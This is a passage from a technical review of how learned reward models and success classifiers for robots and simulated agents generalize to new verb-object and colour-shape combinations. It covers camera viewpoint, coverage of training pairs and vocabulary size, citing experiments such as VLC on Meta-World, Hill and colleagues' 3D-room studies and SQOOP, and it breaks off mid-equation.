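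Alakuijala and colleagues recognize this problem and add videos of failures, which the model must not match to any caption. They made these videos by replacing a demonstrator's actions with random ones 70% of the time. From them, the model learns that a drawer in the picture is not enough to match a caption about a drawer. But the videos probably include few cases in which the robot carries out the opposite instruction, since random movements seldom complete a task.

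Preliminary grasping tests measured how often the model scored the successful video higher than videos in which the robot grasped other objects in the same scene. The rate was 60% when the model encoded video and text separately and compared the results, and 80% when the Transformer processed them together. Penalizing falls in the score raised it to 88%, but with only 19 test scenes, this last improvement amounts to fewer than two scenes. These figures measure the reward model, but they concern the choice of object rather than the verb.

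### Which test tasks were new combinations

To test VLC on unseen tasks, Alakuijala and colleagues sorted Meta-World's 50 tasks alphabetically and withheld every fifth one, leaving 40 for training. They didn't design this split to test combinations, so each task has to be checked individually. Counting from the first name gives the following ten test tasks, which are consistent with those named in the paper's results.

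| Test task | Same verb in training | Same object in training | New verb-object pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open faucet | open drawer, window | close faucet | yes |
| Open door | open drawer, window | close, lock, unlock door | yes |
| Push coffee mug | push puck, block | pull mug | yes |
| Push with stick | push puck, block | pull with stick | yes |
| Pull handle from the side | pull handle, lever, mug | press and pull handle | no, new direction |
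| Slide plate sideways | slide plate | slide plate | no, new direction |
| Press button from above, past a wall | press button | press button | no, new mix of conditions |
| Reach | reach past a wall | none needed | no, easier setting |
| Pick out of hole | pick and place puck | pick and place puck | no, new starting place |
| Assemble | none | disassemble | no, the verb itself is new |

Only four of the ten clearly pair a familiar verb with a familiar object in a new combination. Of these, opening the faucet is especially hard. Every training video of a faucet showed the robot closing it or failing to close it, so each counted as a mismatch for every caption with "open". A model could fit this training data by rejecting "open" whenever a faucet appears.

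The count also depends on how the captions are worded. The original description of the faucet task is "rotate the faucet counter-clockwise", which does not contain "open". It shares the verb "rotate" and the counter-clockwise direction with unlocking a door, and those two movements look more alike than opening a faucet and opening a drawer. *Prediction with Action* (2024) uses the caption "press the button" for several button tasks, so with those captions the button test would not contain a new instruction. Descriptions can also contradict each other. The lever task is to pull the lever down in the Farama Foundation's *Task Descriptions*, but up in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025).

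### How much the reward helped

Alakuijala and colleagues trained policies on six of the ten test tasks, leaving out four that policies could not reliably learn even with Meta-World's hand-designed rewards. They trained each policy from scratch on one task, giving it the simulator's full record of object positions as input. Only the reward model therefore had to generalize to new combinations.

The VLC paper compared VLC with several earlier reward models, each retrained on the same 40 tasks. One was LOReL, from *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021). LOReL is a success classifier that compares the first and last images of an episode. Its training examples of failure include successful episodes played backwards, so a reversed video of a drawer opening counts as a failure to open it. Another was RoboCLIP, which scores a whole video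 but gives its reward only at the end.

The first three numeric columns show the policies' success rates in percent at the point in training where a policy trained with the hand-designed reward solves the task. The last column measures the reward models directly, by how often they gave the highest score to the one successful attempt out of six.

| Reward | 2 easier tasks | 4 harder tasks | All 6 | Right attempt chosen |
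|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success signal only | 39 | 42 | 41 | n/a |
| With RoboCLIP | 46 | 51 | 50 | 46 |
| With LOReL | 57 | 60 | 59 | 36 |
| With VLC | 58 | 79 | 72 | 80 |

The paper's text puts the gain from VLC at 34 percentage points, but the reported success rates give 31. The text also states that the policies learn more than five times as efficiently, while the conclusion puts the efficiency gain at 300%, or about four times. The advantage over LOReL is less certain, because the averages of 72% and 59% have error margins of 11 and 9 points.

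All these policies also received the true success signal, weighted 50 times as heavily as the learned reward. Once a policy had succeeded, this signal could outweigh mistakes in the learned reward. VLC mainly guided the policy towards its first successes, and a model that responded to only part of the instruction could do some of that. For "open the faucet", a reward for approaching the faucet would help. The six tasks also include pulling a handle from the side, a familiar verb-object pair, so the average mixes familiar and new pairs.

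The last column is better evidence of VLC's own judgment. It covers all ten test tasks, and random choice would be right 17% of the time. VLC averaged 80%, but individual tests ranged from 20% to 100%. The five wrong attempts in each test used randomly chosen target positions, so the robot typically reached for or moved something to the wrong place. A model could reject those attempts without knowing the verb. The test also only ranks attempts within one scene, so it does not show whether VLC would give a failure a low score without a success to compare it with, which is what an agent needs early in training.

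Alakuijala and colleagues also trained VLC on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about 698,000 captioned videos from many robots. The resulting rewards raised the policies' average success rate across 25 Meta-World tasks from 58% to 63%. This shows some transfer to a different robot and setting, but the collection is so varied that it is hard to tell which verb-object pairs were new.

### Testing the verb itself

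No video reward model from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been tested on a deliberate split of verbs and objects. *MVR* (2026), which derives rewards from videos taken from several viewpoints, uses ten Meta-World tasks, chosen because a policy can learn them within a million steps. Earlier work also lacks such a test. The reward model in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (2021) takes a video of the desired task instead of an instruction, so it has no words to recombine.

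*ViSTa Dataset* (2024) comes closer to the right kind of test because it groups videos into sets that isolate one ability, such as recognizing objects or the order of actions. A model must match each video to its description. Models of the time, including GPT-4o, reliably judged only the most basic tasks. A set built around verbs would contain videos of the same object undergoing different changes.

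Meta-World has most of the material for such a test. For the instruction "open the faucet", a researcher could give a frozen reward model videos of the faucet opening, the faucet closing and a drawer opening. Only the first video should score highly, and it should score poorly under the familiar instruction "close the faucet". An episode in which the faucet is open from the start would show whether the model detects the change or only the final state.

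## Egocentric views and changing viewpoints

A reward model can evaluate only what its camera shows. A ceiling camera shows the faucet, the drawer and the robot together, but each is small and could be anywhere in the image. A camera on the robot's head or hand gives an *egocentric view*, which is centred on the agent and moves with it. This view covers less of the room but shows the object in use up close, in roughly the same part of every image.

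The best-known evidence that an egocentric view helps with unseen combinations comes from Hill and colleagues. They tested policies trained on programmed rewards, but their experiments are still relevant to reward models because they vary the network's input, and a reward model learns from the same kinds of input.

### From a fixed grid to a 3D room

Hill and colleagues first ran their colour-shape task, with its four held-out pairs, in a grid world viewed from above and in a 3D room viewed from the agent's position. Both worlds had the same number of colours and shapes, but the shapes differed. On the held-out pairs, the policy chose the right object in 91% of episodes in the grid and 97% in the room. With five agents in each world, this difference is not significant (p = 0.20).

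A harder task produced a clear gap between the grid and the 3D room. The agent learned to lift ten objects but to put only three of them on a bed, and was then tested on putting the other seven there. In the nine-by-nine grid, the agent lifted an object by stepping onto its square and put it down by walking to the bed. In the 3D room, it chose among 26 actions for moving, looking and handling objects. Hill and colleagues then added a third condition, a grid in which the agent saw only a five-by-five window that scrolled with it. The table gives average success rates, with the standard deviation over five agents.

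| World and view | Training tasks | Putting the other seven objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view | 0.99 | 0.40 ± 0.14 |
| Grid, scrolling view | 0.93 | 0.60 ± 0.14 |
| 3D room, first-person view | 0.99 | 0.63 ± 0.06 |

The scrolling view made the training tasks harder to learn, but it closed 0.20 of the 0.23 gap between the fixed grid and the 3D room. Hill and colleagues conclude that the view accounts for most of the difference. These estimates are rough because each condition had only five agents. The standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 0.40 for the effect of scrolling, and about −0.13 to 0.19 for the remaining difference between the scrolling grid and the 3D room. Other features of the 3D world might therefore help nearly as much as scrolling does, or might even hurt.

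### What the controls rule out

A scrolling window also hides part of the room. An agent in one corner can't see a bed in the opposite corner and has to remember where it was, and this need for memory might make the policy more robust. To test this, Hill and colleagues enlarged the scrolling window to twice the size of the room, so that everything stayed in view. The success rate was 0.64 ± 0.04, slightly above that of the small window, which argues against partial observability as the cause. This result is also the strongest evidence for the scrolling view, because the interval for the larger window's advantage over the original fixed view runs from about 0.09 to 0.39. However, the larger window also had a lower resolution, with seven pixels per square instead of nine. Hill and colleagues trained agents with a fixed view of the same size and resolution, but they don't report those agents'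 scores.

In the grid, an object that the agent picks up covers the agent completely. With a fixed view, the agent then has to remember which object on screen it is under, whereas in a scrolling view it is always in the middle. As another control, Hill and colleagues showed the agent as a white background behind the object it carried. This did not improve the success rate, which was 0.38 ± 0.07, versus 0.42 for hidden agents in the same comparison.

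Their explanation is that a scrolling image makes perception easier by keeping the agent in the same place, which need not be the centre. On a nine-by-nine grid, for example, the agent and a target can occupy 81 × 80 = 6,480 pairs of squares. In a view that scrolls with the agent, only the offset between the two matters, and there are 17 × 17 − 1 = 288 possible offsets.

A narrower version of this explanation is that the agent's appearance changed when it carried an object. During training the agent carried only three objects, so in the fixed view it always looked like itself or like one of those three. When it picked up one of the other seven in the test, its appearance was new. The white background showed where it was, but Hill and colleagues suspect that three examples were too few for the network to learn to tell the agent from the object it was carrying. If that was the main difficulty,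 the fixed view impaired the agent's ability to find itself more than its ability to combine "put" with a new noun. The colour-shape results fit this reading, since that task involves no carrying and the agent did well on it with the fixed view. A scrolling version of the colour-shape task would be a useful check, but Hill and colleagues do not report one.

A success classifier with a fixed view has a similar difficulty. For "find the red ball", it has to locate the agent, work out which object the agent is facing, and then check that object's colour and shape. In an egocentric view, the faced object always appears in the same place, so red boxes and red keys train the same part of the network that is later used to classify the red ball. However, some instructions depend on things outside the egocentric view. For example, a classifier cannot confirm that the ball is on the bed if the bed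 is behind the agent.

### A still image and a moving agent

One comparison by Hill and colleagues comes close to testing a success classifier. They trained two networks on the same colour-shape instructions in the 3D world, with the same design except for the last layer. One was a classifier that received the first image of an episode, showing two objects, and learned from labels to answer "left" or "right". The other was an agent that started from the same view but could move and look around, and earned reward by bumping into the correct object.

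On the training instructions, the classifier's accuracy was 95% and the agent's was 100%. On the held-out pairs, the classifier's accuracy fell to 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points over five runs, while the agent's stayed at 100%. The classifier's 80% is only slightly above the 75% that a classifier ignoring colour would score on an even mix of distractors. However, its 95% in training shows that it used both words for familiar pairs.

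The difference between classifier and agent is highly significant (p < 0.0001), but all the runs shared the same four test pairs.

The classifier's task also differs from judging success. It chose which of two objects better fitted the instruction, whereas a success classifier has to decide whether the object in front of the agent fits at all, often without another object to compare it with. That could make a success classifier less accurate than 80%. But a success classifier usually has a closer view of the object, because it judges the end of an episode, while this one had to judge from the starting position.

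### Separating the possible causes

Hill and colleagues attribute the agent's advantage to its richer variety of views, which they liken to data augmentation, or enlarging a training set with altered copies of its images. But the two networks differed in several ways at once. The agent received many images of each object in an episode, while the classifier received only one. The agent also saw the objects from close by, and Hill and colleagues suggest that distance may explain the classifier's errors on familiar pairs. The agent learned from rewards instead of labels, and during the test it could look again before choosing.

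A reward model usually learns from labels, so any benefit of learning by trial and error would not carry over to it. Training a reward model on footage from a moving camera would therefore achieve little if that benefit explains most of the 20-point gap, but it could help a great deal if closer or more varied images explain it.

An experiment could separate these causes by turning the agent's recordings into training data for success classifiers. All the classifiers would have the same design, the same colour-shape pairs, the same kind of yes-or-no labels and the same number of training steps. Only the images would differ:

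| Distance | One image per scene | Twenty images per scene |
|---|---|---|
| Far | closest to the original classifier | adds variety only |
| Near | adds detail only | adds both |

Every classifier would then classify the same near and far images of held-out pairs, and the researcher would count errors separately for distractors of the right shape and of the right colour. If one near image per scene worked as well as twenty, the agent's advantage probably came from seeing detail. If twenty far images closed the gap, it came from variety. The researcher could measure the value of a second look by giving a classifier the agent's whole approach instead of a single image. If a gap remained after all these tests, that would suggest the training signal was responsible. Repeating the experiment with other held-out pairs would show whether the answer depends on the original four.

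Existing studies cover parts of this design. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested a success classifier on 459 robot episodes from laboratories and robots that were absent from its robot-specific training data. The classifier's AUROC was 0.776 with only the final image and 0.890 with ten images from the whole episode plus the final images from any other cameras. This shows that more images help when the classifier judges an episode, but not whether more images per object during training would help with new pairings. The ten images also show how the scene changed, which matters for many robot tasks but not for recognizing a red ball.

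In *TAVIS*, Spigler (2026) compared camera views while holding the training signal constant, but for policies rather than reward models. He recorded human-controlled demonstrations in simulation with a moving head camera and a fixed camera at the same time, then trained policies to imitate them from one view or the other. All the policies also had wrist cameras. The fixed camera showed the whole workspace, while the head camera had a narrower view that the policy could direct. Averaged over a set of five tasks, the head camera raised success rates by 8 to 26 percentage points, depending on the robot and the learning method. Since all the policies learned by imitation, the training signal cannot explain this gain. But the head camera could also bring a target into closer view during the test, so the gain could come from better training images, better test images, or both. The benefit also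 varied by task, and the tests used new positions rather than deliberately withheld word pairings.

### Cameras on hands and centred game screens

A robot arm's camera can likewise be fixed beside the table or mounted on the hand. Hsu, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands*, point out that if the hand and a cube move together across the table, the hand camera's image hardly changes. The hand camera thus provides much the same invariance as Hill and colleagues' scrolling grid.

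Hsu and colleagues trained policies to grasp a cube in simulation using either a hand-mounted or a fixed camera, then changed the table's height, its texture or the surrounding objects. In these altered scenes, policies trained by imitation had a success rate of 92% with the hand camera and 64% with the fixed one. For reinforcement learning, the rates were 95% and 47%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they average each run's three best scores. On a real robot grasping a sponge, the success rate was 85% with either camera under training conditions, but in altered scenes it was 52% with the hand camera and 20% with the fixed one.

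In one of their experiments, the reward came from a discriminator trained adversarially, as in GAIL. With the hand camera, the agent needed only five demonstrations to master the task in new arrangements of the training environment. With the fixed camera, it did much worse even with 25. Adding distractors let the discriminator easily tell demonstrations from attempts without using the grasp, the weakness that Xu and Denil describe. The agent still learned a good deal with the hand camera, but made little progress with the fixed camera, even with eight times as many demonstrations. This suggests that a narrower view can protect a learned reward from irrelevant details. However, the scores measure the agent's success, so they do not separate the discriminator's contribution to the benefit from the policy's.

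In two of six further tasks, policies using the hand camera learned and generalized worse than those using the fixed camera because the target started outside the hand camera's view. Combining both cameras gave an average success rate of 67% over the six tasks in new starting positions, slightly below the 70% for the hand camera alone, because the fixed camera let the policy overfit to the training scenes. Hsu and colleagues raised this to 84% by limiting how much information the network could take from the fixed camera.

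In grid games, centring the view on the player is not always enough for a policy to generalize to new levels. In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2020), Ye, Khalifa and colleagues trained policies on a small set of levels and tested them on new ones. They shifted the image to keep the player in the centre, cropped it to the player's surroundings, and turned it so that the player always faced up. The table gives the percentage of new levels won in three of their games.

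| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.0 | 0.4 | 49.0 |
| Centred | 3.8 | 1.0 | 86.1 |
| Centred and cropped | 14.9 | 5.2 | 90.7 |
| Centred, cropped and turned | 62.9 | 22.0 | 86.4 |

Centring without cropping corresponds to Hill and colleagues' large scrolling window. It was decisive in Solarfox, where the player must stay away from bullets and the edges of the map, but made almost no difference in Zelda, where the player must find its way around walls. Cropping did help in Zelda, although it didn't in Hill and colleagues' control. With only five training levels, a policy that sees the whole map can memorize each one, whereas local surroundings recur across levels.

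In Simple Zelda, the key and door were always to the player's left in training and to its right in the test. Rotating the image helped most here, because a target on either side can then appear straight ahead. At first, the policies inferred the original direction from the rotated pixels of the player's figure and kept using memorized routes, until Ye and colleagues replaced the figure with a plain square. All these results concern policies on new levels, without instructions whose parts could be recombined.

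### When the reward model's camera changes

An egocentric camera moves constantly, so training covers many viewpoints. If a reward model is trained with a fixed camera, moving the tripod may produce a viewpoint that was not in its training data. Policies can be very sensitive to such a change. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports that, in simulation, new camera positions lowered the average success rate of the robot policy π0.5 by 16 percentage points, but lowered the average for a policy designed for varying cameras by only 0.8 points.

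Learned judges are also sensitive to changes in viewpoint. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models, which process images and text together, a series of images from a completed robot task and asked them to estimate from one further image how far the task had progressed. When that image came from a different camera, GPT-5's average error rose from 14.6 to 20.5 points on a 100-point scale, but it ranked the stages of the task equally well (a rank correlation of 0.89 in both cases). For the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the error rose from 16.8 to 30.9 and the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.51. A reward that depends only on whether the agent is getting closer could tolerate the kind of error GPT-5 made, but a success classifier with a fixed threshold might not.

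Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model for this task. Training reduced its error on both kinds of image. After training, changing the camera lowered the correlation by 0.05, down from 0.14, but still raised the error by about as much as before (4.9 points, compared with 4.2). The trained model classified 11.7% of the answerable questions as unanswerable when the camera changed, compared with 0.1% with the camera unchanged.

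*MARVL* (2026) tests the reward itself by switching the camera every five steps while a simulated robot carries out a task correctly. The reward from an unadapted vision-language model fluctuated sharply, but the reward from the paper's fine-tuned image encoder stayed consistent. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) found that a fine-tuned vision-language model judged real robot tasks under unfamiliar visual conditions, including new camera positions, better than a purpose-built reward model.

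However, fine-tuning does not always make a reward model robust to new camera angles. In *AnyviewMeter*, Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) adapted Robometer, the reward model from Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, to four simulated tasks filmed from many directions. They measured its error in estimating progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is for a version that processed views from two cameras together and also received each camera's position and direction.

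| Task | One camera, familiar angles | One camera, far outside them | Two cameras, one far outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.107 | 0.099 | 0.034 |
| Push a cube | 0.074 | 0.163 | 0.043 |
| Stack cubes | 0.140 | 0.135 | 0.045 |
| Insert a peg | 0.059 | 0.112 | 0.031 |

With one camera, the error roughly doubled at unfamiliar angles in two tasks and hardly changed in the others. The two-camera version was much more accurate, but one of its cameras always stayed in the same familiar place. Adding a camera does not always help. When Tu and colleagues averaged the original Robometer's estimates from its best and worst cameras in one task, the correlation with true progress fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Information about the camera's position helped a single-camera model, but no more at new angles than at familiar ones. All these comparisons rest on single training runs.

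None of these tests of judges deliberately combined a new viewpoint with a withheld pairing, and the effects of the two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a reward model has learned "red" only from boxes and keys filmed from above, and then wrongly rejects a red ball filmed from the side. The error could come from the new pairing or the new viewpoint. To find out which, a researcher would also need to test the red ball from above and a red box from the side.

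There is also little evidence so far that a wrist camera improves a reward model's accuracy the way it improves many policies. Tu and colleagues scored their fine-tuned Robometer on three real tasks using each camera alone. The average error was 0.104 with the fixed camera and 0.107 with the wrist camera. But the model had trained on both cameras and the same tasks, so the test did not include the kind of change that exposed the fixed camera's weakness in Hsu and colleagues' experiments. The recordings also contained no failed attempts, so the test could not show which view is better for rejecting the wrong object.

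*MVR* changed the cameras used for the reward and measured the effect on policies. Adding a wrist camera left the average success rate over ten simulated tasks about the same (0.51 with it, 0.54 without). Policies did better on tasks that depend on close contact, such as unplugging a peg, and slightly worse on some that mainly require broad arm movements, such as pushing an object back. The best camera for a reward model may therefore depend on the verb in the instruction.

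## How much variety the training data needs

Researchers often attribute success on new combinations to diverse training data. Diversity can mean the number of distinct atoms, the share of their combinations that training covers, or the number of examples of each combination. Suppose a reward model learns colours and shapes from labelled images, and each colour appears with the same number of shapes, called its partners. The table shows three ways to change a small training set.

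| Training set | Colours × shapes | Partners per colour | Pairs covered | Images per pair | Total images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 × 6 | 2 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 100 | 1,200 |
| More examples | 6 × 6 | 2 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 400 | 4,800 |
| More coverage | 6 × 6 | 4 | 24 of 36 (67%) | 50 | 1,200 |
| More atoms | 12 × 12 | 4 | 48 of 144 (33%) | 25 | 1,200 |

When each of *n* colours and *n* shapes appears with *k* partners, training covers *k*/*n* of the pairs. The last row keeps that share at a third but doubles the number of partners. An experiment that adds atoms at constant coverage therefore also shows each atom in more combinations, so it can be hard to tell which change affected the result.

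### One partner or eighteen

The clearest evidence on partners comes from *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018), which trained networks to judge whether a statement is true of an image. (Bahdanau also led the separate AGILE study.) Each image in the dataset, SQOOP, contains five letters or digits in random positions, and a typical statement is that an A is to the left of a B. A success classifier has the same kind of task, with an instruction in place of the statement. The scores therefore measure how accurately the networks judge rather than how well a policy acts, but the study did not train an agent on those judgments.

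SQOOP's false statements are hard negatives. If "A is left of B" is false, the image still contains both letters, some other character is left of the B, and the A is left of some other character. A network that ignored either letter would always answer yes and be right half the time.

The statements use 36 characters and four relations. In training, Bahdanau and colleagues paired each character on the left of a statement with a fixed number of partners on the right, and they tested the networks on all the other pairs. The training set always contained a million examples, so more partners meant fewer images for each statement. The last two columns give accuracy on new pairs.

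| Partners per character | Pairs covered | Images per statement | MAC | Tree, learned word assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | about 6,900 | 86.3% | 72.8% |
| 2 | 6% | about 3,500 | 90.8% | 97.2% |
| 18 | 51% | about 390 | 99.5% | 99.8% |

MAC is a general-purpose network that answers a question in steps, attending to some of the words at each step. The tree network has two modules that process the image separately and a third that combines their results. In the version shown here, the network has to learn which words each module should use. When the designers instead assigned one character to each of the first two modules and the relation to the third, the tree network was nearly perfect even with one partner. FiLM, the technique that failed on new pairs in BabyAI, reached only 65.3% with one partner.

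Accuracy rose even though the number of images per statement fell to one eighteenth. With only one partner per character, the second character in a statement is redundant. If every training statement that begins with A ends with B, a network can learn to look for a B whenever the first character is A, and it will then look for a B even when the statement ends with C. Adding a second partner makes this shortcut fail on half of the training statements that begin with A.

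A modular design was not enough by itself. When the same three modules were connected in a chain, they performed barely above chance on new pairs after training with one partner, and still did badly after training with 18. The chain had little difficulty when training included every pair, so its problem was generalizing to new ones. Variety and structure can partly replace each other, since the tree that had to learn its word assignment needed two partners to match the fixed tree with one.

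Error rates also varied widely between runs. With one partner, 3 of 15 MAC runs had an error rate of about 0.5%, compared with an average of 13.7%. With two partners, nine of ten runs of the learned tree were almost perfect, and the tenth had an error rate of 26%. As with gSCAN's yellow squares, the solution a network finds apparently depends on chance.

Even high accuracy on such a test may not be enough for a reward. In the first section's example, 20 of 1,000 states were successes. If MAC's errors were equally common on true and false statements, its precision on those 1,000 states would be 17% at 90.8% accuracy and 79% at 99.5%. This assumes that every failure is as hard to classify as SQOOP's false statements, which is pessimistic for an untrained agent but less so for one that has learned to approach the wrong object.

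### Negation

In another policy experiment in a 3D room, Hill and colleagues varied how many words the agent learned to negate. In each episode, the agent faced two objects. For "find a box" it had to go to the box, and for "find a not box" it had to go to the other object. The agent learned the positive instruction for every object but the negated one for only some. The researchers then tested it on negated instructions for eight other words.

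| Words negated in training | Share of all words | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on the eight new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 43% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 83% | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 93% | 0.91 | 0.78 |

With six words, the agent did worse than the 0.50 expected from guessing. When told to avoid the racket, it was more likely to go to the racket than to the other object. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned each negation as a list, so that "not a book" meant one of the other five objects in the set. Such a list doesn't cover "not a racket", but the agent did know "find a racket", and falling back on that would take it to the wrong object. An additive model of the kind described earlier would make the same mistake, because a match between the word "racket" and a racket had only ever counted in the object's favour.

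A success classifier with this fault would reward the agent for finding the racket and reject the correct object.

The number of words and the coverage rose together in this experiment. Between 40 and 100 words, coverage rose only from 83% to 93%, but accuracy improved by 0.18, nearly as much as the 0.20 gained between 6 and 40. This suggests that the number of words matters apart from coverage. But the set of 100 also added new kinds of object, such as furniture and kitchen appliances, and the wider range of objects could have helped as much as the larger number.

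### Lifting and putting

Verbs that work the same way on every object were much easier. Hill and colleagues trained the agent to find 43 objects and to lift 31 of them, then told it to lift the other 12. Its accuracy was nearly perfect, with success defined as holding the right object more than half a metre up for two seconds. The result was the same when the agent had lifted every object in training but only under instructions that named a colour, such as "lift a green object". In that version, the agent had already practised the movement on each object, and only the pairing of "lift" with the object's name was new.

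In the putting task, the agent had to place one of three small objects on a bed or a tray. It succeeded over 90% of the time with objects it had only lifted in training. In the smaller version of this task, which Hill and colleagues used to compare the 3D room with a grid, the success rate was 63% in the same kind of room with the same first-person view. Viewpoint therefore cannot explain the difference, but several other things changed between the two versions.

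| | Larger version | Smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| Objects put somewhere in training | 18 | 3 |
| Objects only lifted in training | 10 | 7 |
| Share of objects put in training | 64% | 30% |
| Destinations | bed or tray | bed |
| Success in putting the other objects | over 90% | 63% |

The larger version had more atoms, more partners for "put" and higher coverage, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Its agent also had to choose between two destinations, which should have made the task harder. This strengthens the case that some kind of variety was responsible for the better result.

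These successes depend on simple physics. Hill and colleagues note that lifting in their simulator hardly depends on an object's shape, and that control is far simpler than in the real world. Eighteen objects may be enough to learn "put" when the movement is nearly the same for each, but that number is a poor guide to how many objects a verb such as "open" would need.

### A larger vocabulary at the same coverage

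In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) changed only the vocabulary and always trained on a third of the possible commands. Their simulated robot has two wheels, an arm and a low-resolution camera, and it receives commands such as "push left the red pillar". The scores again measure a policy, which was trained on programmed rewards for success and an added reward for curiosity.

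| Vocabulary | Possible commands | Trained commands | Trained commands per verb | Success on new commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 verbs, 4 colours, 3 objects | 48 | 16 | 4 | 29% |
| 6 verbs, 6 colours, 5 objects | 180 | 60 | 10 | 85.1% |

Both robots had high success rates on the trained commands. Each trained for 60,000 rounds, so the one with the larger vocabulary practised each command about a quarter as often. As in SQOOP, spreading the same amount of training over more combinations helped with new combinations.

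The two vocabularies also differ in difficulty. The robot learned "push left" and "push right" more slowly than the other verbs, and these make up half of the small vocabulary but only a third of the large one. This difference cannot account for much of the gap. With the large vocabulary, the robot averaged at least 78% on the four verbs that both vocabularies share, even assuming it scored perfectly on the other two.

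The feedback is a more serious complication, because a voice named any goal the robot achieved, even by accident. The robot may have heard some of the withheld sentences this way, and a larger vocabulary could have given it more such examples. Still, the experiment shows that the same percentage of coverage can produce very different results. In earlier work with a robot arm, the same research group trained on 80% of verb-noun combinations. Success on new combinations was 57% with three verbs and three nouns, and 71% with five verbs and eight nouns.

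### What the words contribute

An instruction such as "find the red ball" names the colour and the shape separately, so the wording itself could help a network separate them. Hill and colleagues tested this with a task that an agent could learn without instructions. A grid contained four objects of one kind and four of another, for example red squares and blue squares. One kind was correct, and the agent earned a point for each correct object until it had collected all four or touched a wrong one. An agent with language was told which kind was correct, while an agent without it had to guess first and use the result to choose the rest.

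The two kinds always differed in either colour or shape, but not both. Training used half the possible colour-shape pairs and the test used the other half. To make the comparison fair, Hill and colleagues counted only episodes in which the agent's first choice was correct. The agent without language did somewhat worse at first, both in training and on new pairs, but the difference became negligible with more training. Its performance on new pairs was well above chance.

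Varied objects and rewards can be enough for a policy to handle new colour-shape pairs. Hill and colleagues call this result inconclusive about the role of language. The result also has limited relevance to reward models, because the agent in the experiment only had to recognize more objects like the one it had just collected. A reward model must learn which colour the word "red" refers to, and it can only learn this from data that contain the word.

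Whether an agent learns from single words before two-word instructions may also matter. In *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023) trained agents to walk to objects of five colours and five shapes in a 3D room. They withheld one shape for each colour, leaving 20 pairs for training and 5 for testing. Some agents received two-word instructions such as "red cube" from the beginning. Others first learned from single words, so that "red" could refer to a red object of any shape and "cube" to a cube of any colour. The table shows how many episodes with two-word instructions the agents needed to reach a set standard.

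| Training | Training pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word instructions from the start | 67,400 | 94,800 |
| Single words first | 600 | 5,500 |

Lin and colleagues report this as a 100-fold speed-up on training pairs and a 20-fold speed-up on held-out pairs. Those figures leave out the single-word training, which took 168,000 episodes. With that training included, the second group needed about 173,500 episodes to reach the standard on held-out pairs, 1.8 times as many as the first. The shortcut only saves time if the agent has to learn the single words anyway or can reuse them for other tasks.

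A test with three-word instructions such as "red sphere cylinder", which referred to two shapes of the same colour, provides better evidence for the curriculum. On unseen combinations, the agents that had learned single words first earned an average reward of 5.5, where reaching the target is worth 10. Agents trained for the same total number of episodes on two-word instructions alone averaged −23.2, down from −5.1 at 67,400 episodes, so the extra training had made them worse. Each average covers only three agents, but the difference between the averages is far larger than the variation within each group.

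Single-word instructions prevent an agent from storing "red cube" as one unit, because it has to accept a red cube, a red sphere and a red prism equally as answers to "red". A reward model could get the same training from labels for "find something red", and GridLU's instructions already include such phrases. However, Lin and colleagues tested only policies, and their agents probably spent much of the 168,000 episodes learning to see and navigate, which a reward model judging still images doesn't need to do.

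### Scale against coverage

Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about whether larger datasets and networks produce compositional generalization. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, conclude that adding data does not help unless it also makes the data more diverse. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, conclude that increasing data and model size is enough if training covers the range of tasks well.

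Uselis and colleagues trained image classifiers to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, and tested them on new pairs. A reward model has to recognize the same properties, although these classifiers received no instructions and gave no rewards. When each property had three values, and each value was paired with only one value of the other property in training, quadrupling the number of training images made little difference. Accuracy was nearly perfect on familiar pairs but still fell by 60–80% on new ones.

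That experiment is an extreme case. If every red object is a box and every box is red, no number of images can show whether "red" refers to the colour or the shape. The result therefore doesn't show that extra examples are useless when each value is paired with several others. In text, *\*-CFQ* (2020) found that larger training sets kept reducing errors on new compounds, though the task remained hard at every size. Tinker and colleagues likewise found that doubling training time on the same 60 commands raised the performance of a robot without the curiosity reward from 41% to 80.8% on new commands.

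Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy on new pairs depended heavily on coverage, the share of possible pairs used in training. Below about 10% coverage, accuracy was no better than chance. It reached 60–80% between 25% and 75% coverage, and above 75% it exceeded 90% on most of their datasets. These figures are optimistic because the researchers picked the version of each network that scored best on the test pairs. Adding more values also helped, but coverage rose too, from 67% with three values to 90% with ten, because that experiment withheld only one partner per value.

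Many of the tests described earlier fall in the favourable range. Hill and colleagues' crossed split covers 96% of the colour-shape pairs, and Lin and colleagues' split covers 80%. Success on such tests may not carry over to ordinary data, where coverage is sparse. Uselis and colleagues counted adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and found that most pairs never occurred, even among common words.

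They also explain why high coverage should not always be necessary. Suppose that a network's internal features are additive, so that the features of a red ball are the sum of a part for red and a part for ball. Then

features(red ball) = features(red box) + features(blue ball) − features(blue box)

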